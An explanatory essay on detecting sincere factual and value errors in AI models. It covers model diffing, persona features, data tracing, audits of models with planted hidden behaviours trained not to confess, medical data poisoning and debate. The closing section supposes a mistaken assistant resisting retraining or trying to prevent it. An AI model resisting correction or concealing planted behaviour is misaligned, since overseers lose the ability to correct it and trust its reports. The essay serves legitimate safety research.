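Moral realists hold that some judgments of harm are correct whatever anyone thinks, so a whole society can be wrong. On this view, a model that disagrees with everyone might be right, but a monitor based on public opinion would still flag it. Other philosophers define the right standard as what people would accept if they were better informed and had thought about it carefully. Both views explain how majorities have been wrong in the past, but neither provides a list of correct answers that a monitor could use.

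A monitor can avoid some of these disputes by considering how widely people share a judgment. It could raise an alarm when a model rejects a judgment that nearly everyone shares, and otherwise report which groups the model disagrees with. This still favours existing opinion, but it doesn't present a disputed view as a fact. In the medicines example, almost everyone would object to an assistant that gives internal bleeding no weight at all. But reasonable patients and doctors may differ over whether better pain relief is worth a 1% risk of bleeding, so an assistant that accepts the risk is not necessarily wrong.

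## Checks against other models, training data, experts and outcomes

A monitor that has a record of the facts and a standard of harm can ask the model what it believes and check the answers against both. Unlike a lying model, which would try to give answers that avoid trouble, a model that is sincerely wrong has no motive to hide its view. If it wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together, it will say so to anyone who asks. The hard part is thinking to ask about those two medicines and recognising that the answer is wrong.

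Experiments give some support for asking models openly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted unusual behaviours in models, such as always flattering the user. The models often admitted to these when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. But a model doesn't need to notice a mistake to describe a habit of flattery. A model with a false belief can't list it among its errors, because it thinks the belief is true, so a monitor has to ask about the subject of the belief.

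### How many questions to ask

Suppose the assistant holds a harmful false belief on 1% of topics. If a monitor picks n topics at random and experts judge every answer correctly, the chance of meeting at least one of these beliefs is

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the assistant has such beliefs on 1% of topics, the chance of finding at least one is 63% after checking 100 topics and 95% after checking 300. If all 300 answers are correct, a monitor can be about 95% confident that the assistant has such beliefs on no more than 1% of topics. If the true rate is 0.1%, the monitor needs to check about 3,000 topics for a 95% chance of finding one. If the rate is 1% but the experts overlook half of the errors they see, it needs about 600 topics instead of 300.

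The calculation holds even if the errors cluster, for example in one class of medicines, as long as the monitor chooses its questions at random. If it instead asked 30 questions in each of ten fields that seemed important, it could miss the one field that contained all the errors.

Random sampling can estimate how common false beliefs are, but it is unlikely to find a particular one. A thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs, so a random sample of 300 pairs has only a 0.06% chance of including the two that a patient is taking. A monitor can improve its chances by favouring pairs that patients often ask about, or those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. It then relies on people's judgement of what is dangerous, which may come from the same old leaflets.

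The same arithmetic applies to evaluative errors. The monitor describes situations instead of naming topics, asks what the assistant expects to happen and whether that would be acceptable, and has people judge both answers. Direct questioning can therefore find both kinds of error if someone knows the right answer. Most other methods help a monitor choose questions or judge the replies.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

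If developers suspect that a recent round of training went wrong, they can compare the model before and after it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did this with the scores that each version gives to every possible next token. They ran both versions on ordinary web text and calculated

Δ(v) = score of token v after training − score of token v before training

At each point in the text, the researchers noted which tokens had gained the most, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes and about code comments. When they grouped tokens that tended to rise together, one group contained "Cake", "culinary" and the Chinese word for baking, and another contained "Script" and "Code". In a model with many planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of them.

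Investigators can also compare a model's activations before and after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this on 33 models, 20 of which had learned planted false facts. An agent built on GPT-5 received the differences in readable form and could send five prompts to both versions. It identified at least the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On a stricter grade, which required specific details for false facts, the figures were 30% and 1%.

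These models were probably easy cases. When the researchers mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent could reliably identify even the broad subject. Ordinary training as a chat assistant also left little or no trace. Kocher and colleagues did better on mixed data, but they too tested models with fairly narrow training.

The comparison shows an investigator what the training was about, but not whether the model learned something false. Someone who sees "cake" and "culinary" still has to ask about oven temperatures and know that 450°F is too hot. Knowing the topic is still a great help if the alternative is to ask about everything. For example, an assistant recently trained on medical leaflets might show a rise in words related to tablets and doses, and the monitor could then use its 300 questions on medicines.

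A comparison may also pick out the wrong difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume that its user is female. Two comparison methods missed the assumption and instead reported a real side effect of the training, which was that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed. Reporting differences that don't exist seems to be less of a problem, at least for one method. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared a model with an identical copy and found no features that looked like the result of training.

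### Features that signal a bad character

Some comparisons look for signs of bad values. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, which made them emergently misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify 2.1 million features in the model's activations. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, before and after this training, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then amplified each of the top 1,000 features in the original model to see which made it misbehave, and narrowed these down to ten.

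The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, becoming much more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Visible misbehaviour began with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

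Wang and colleagues describe a simpler method that Soligo and others used in 2025. They subtracted a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average activations over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that misaligned models trained independently have nearly the same direction. A monitor could therefore find the direction in a model known to be misaligned and look for it in another version of the same model.

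Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. However, most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment. The researchers had to read feature descriptions to pick about 30 per model to test, and only a fifth of these caused misalignment.

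Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that brought it out, and compared two versions of the model separated by only a little training. The features also have specific effects. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while amplifying a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. An assistant that learned bad advice from a leaflet written in a serious tone might show neither feature.

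Comparing two versions of a model can reveal factual and evaluative errors, but only those the model acquired between the two versions. If the assistant came to believe during its initial training on web text that the medicines were safe, every later version will share that belief. A developer could compare the assistant with a model trained on different text, but the two would also differ in many harmless ways.

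### Tracing a belief to its source

The training data may show where the assistant got its belief. If the source is a leaflet from 1985, that is a good reason to consult a pharmacist, though it doesn't prove the belief false.

The most direct way is to search the training data for the assistant's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's open models and finds passages in the training data that contain the same strings of words. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds, because the researchers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much like an index. They warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The search also depends on exact wording. In tests on computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance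 Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables broke up the matches, and the true source of longer snippets often no longer came first. The same problem would arise if an assistant put the leaflet's advice in its own words.

Influence estimates do not need matching words. They estimate how the assistant's answer would change if developers removed one passage and trained the model again:

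influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training passage, and q is the question together with the model's answer. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. ∇L is the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. If the gradients for z and q point in similar directions, training on z makes q more likely. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss around the trained model. Researchers approximate H because large models have too many parameters to calculate it exactly.

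*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied an estimate of this kind to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages it had trained on. The ten most influential passages included one that stated the fact for 51.5% of facts, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But one more step of training on the passages from the influence estimate raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with only 0.83% for those from the keyword search. So the text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's answer.

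They also traced 1,592 answers marked as wrong, which is closer to the case of the two medicines. For 28.5% of these, they found a passage that supported the answer, and many of the answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model had placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, but both countries have one. Most of the other passages matched the question only partly, which suggests that the model had been guessing. When it wrongly said that the word "Présent" was English, one of the top passages was a web page repeating that an entry was "only available in English". In such cases no document taught the model the error, so tracing can show only that the model tends to guess.

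Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then selected the facts that a model got right only when its training data included those sentences, so the estimates should have ranked those sentences near the top. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and at most 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. With one of the better methods, about two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part.

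Removing the sentences also had surprisingly little effect overall, lowering the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts that its training data supported by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. If larger models behave similarly, a developer who deletes the old leaflet and retrains the assistant may find that it still believes the medicines are safe. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

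Values are even harder to trace. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found stories about villains and texts about domination and control. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers had cleaned up the texts and presented them as answers to questions. When they instead trained the models on new questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material, up to 10.8% of responses were misaligned. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's writing style made the difference.

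Tracing is therefore more promising for factual errors than for evaluative ones. It requires access to the training data, which most developers keep secret. Vetter and colleagues had to use a public collection of web pages instead.

### Audits by people who do not know the flaw

An audit tests whether people can find a flaw without knowing what it is, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Kocher and colleagues note that the model had 52 biases to uncover, and that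 some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

Human audits are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, using two methods of planting the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours include a secret preference for Russia's interests, withholding information from users who might harm animals, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but nobody else's. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

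| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unformatted texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the tool dictates | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated test | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

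The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts, so the agent doesn't have to think of them all. For example, the agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic through chat alone, because it had no reason to mention the company. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and, on some versions of the model, found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

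As the bottom row shows, steering a model's activations towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. The problem with the automated test was that its conversations mostly concern dramatic subjects such as sabotage, so agents that read the summaries tended to look for more of the same.

Some models were also much harder to audit than others. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from examples instead of descriptions, and had gone through the more effective training against confessing. A sincerely mistaken model hasn't learned to conceal anything, so in this respect it should be easier to audit.

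In another respect it should be harder, because most of the 14 behaviours are preferences or habits that can appear in many conversations, and none is a single false fact. An assistant that is wrong only about two medicines behaves normally until someone mentions both. The chat-only agents that had to identify planted false facts and other narrow training did poorly even with 50 prompts. An audit therefore seems more likely to reveal a mistaken value that affects much of what a model does than an isolated factual error.

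### Experts and other models as judges

Once a monitor has the assistant's answer, someone has to recognise that it is wrong. A pharmacist is the obvious judge for the two medicines. Experts can judge facts and values, but they are expensive, and adding more of them helps only if they make different mistakes. If two pharmacists each independently miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they learned from the same outdated textbook, the second will catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

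Experts can also record what they know in a database, so that a program can check a model's claims against it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) compares a model's medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs interact with each other. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when the researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation, harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change. The comparison with the knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct.

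This method works very well for the factual error because it doesn't depend on whether the assistant is sincere. It fails if the database is out of date or doesn't include the combination. It can't show whether bleeding is acceptable in exchange for pain relief, although it could flag an assistant that recommends a combination the database lists as dangerous.

When no expert knows the answer, developers may set up a debate in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a third model judges which has the better case. This could expose a sincere error even if both debaters hold it. If both believe the medicines are safe, one must still argue that they are dangerous, and may find evidence that neither had considered. Models will readily argue for a position they are given, as the Qwen model did when it set out to prove theorems and their negations. But the debaters can only use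 evidence that they know or can look up. If both have read only old leaflets, the one arguing for danger will lose because its case is weak. In debates about values, the judge may also share the debaters' mistake.

A simpler approach is to let several models vote. When three models are each wrong on 10% of combinations, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still on 10% if they all make the same mistakes.

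Some scoring rules use agreement directly, so that developers can reward accurate answers without an answer key. One version is

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

The second term stops models from scoring well by always giving the same answer. Suppose half of all combinations are unsafe, and two models each judge 90% of the combinations correctly, with errors spread evenly between safe and unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, they agree on the same question with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their answers to different questions match by chance half the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree on the same question and score 0.50. The rule gives a higher score to the pair whose errors are harder to find, and training on it could make models' mistakes more alike.

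Models trained on similar text probably share many errors. They learn the same popular misconceptions, and Scherrer and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed especially strongly even on ambiguous moral questions. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement is more useful, because if a question has a single answer, at least one of the models must be wrong. A monitor could ask two models about all 499,500 pairs of medicines and send only the disagreements to a pharmacist. This method also works for moral judgments, except that a disagreement may be reasonable. A model trained on deliberately different sources, such as recent clinical guidelines alone, would give a better second opinion than another general assistant.

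### Checking against what happened

Experts, databases and other models all ultimately rely on what somebody has written. Outcomes don't, so they can reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

Suppose the assistant gives patients on the two medicines a 2% chance of internal bleeding, and 60 of the next 1,000 bleed. It expected about 20. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than nine or ten in either direction, so its belief is almost certainly wrong for these patients. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score,

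score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The assistant scores 0.0580, and a forecaster who said 6% would score 0.0564. The difference looks trivial although the assistant underestimated the danger by a factor of three. For rare harms, it is therefore better to compare the number of predicted cases with the number of actual ones than to rely on an overall score.

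Even a clear excess doesn't show that the combination caused the bleeding, since patients who take both medicines may already have been sicker. A monitor needs a similar group of patients who took only one of the medicines for comparison. If the combination raises the risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, each group would need about 23,500 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few developers will ever have such records for most subjects their models give advice on.

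Advice also changes which outcomes a monitor sees. If the assistant wrongly warns patients against a safe combination of medicines, they won't take it, and there will be no record of them taking it safely. Errors that make a model too cautious are therefore harder to find this way than errors that make it too bold. Some outcomes also come too late, since a false belief about a medicine's long-term effects could take decades to show up.

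Outcomes mainly test factual beliefs. To score advice, a monitor also has to decide how much each outcome matters:

value of the advice = relief − w × harm

The record shows how much relief patients got and how many bled, but not how much weight, w, to give the bleeding. The advice of an assistant that gives bleeding a small w may look excellent when judged by that same w. The patients are probably the best source for the weight. If most of those who bled say they would not have taken the combination had they known the risk, their answers are evidence of an evaluative error as well as a record of harm.

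### When the model still disagrees

Correcting an error that a check has found can be easy. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and brought its misalignment score almost to zero by training it on 120 examples of secure code. However, they expect correction to be this easy only for this specific kind of misalignment, and some other harmful behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after longer training.

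A model that is sincerely wrong might also resist correction in good faith. When challenged, some of the models that Slocum and colleagues had taught false facts tried to persuade their opponent. An assistant convinced that the medicines are safe could see new training as a mistake that would deprive patients of good pain relief. If it could act on its own, it might try to prevent the training.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period. One reason it gives is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model can accept this argument without doubting any particular belief, as long as it accepts that training is imperfect and that a false belief would feel the same to it as a true one, or at least play the same part in its reasoning.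 The people who oversee the model can also be wrong, so it should still be free to explain why it thinks the medicines are safe, which would also give them something specific to check.
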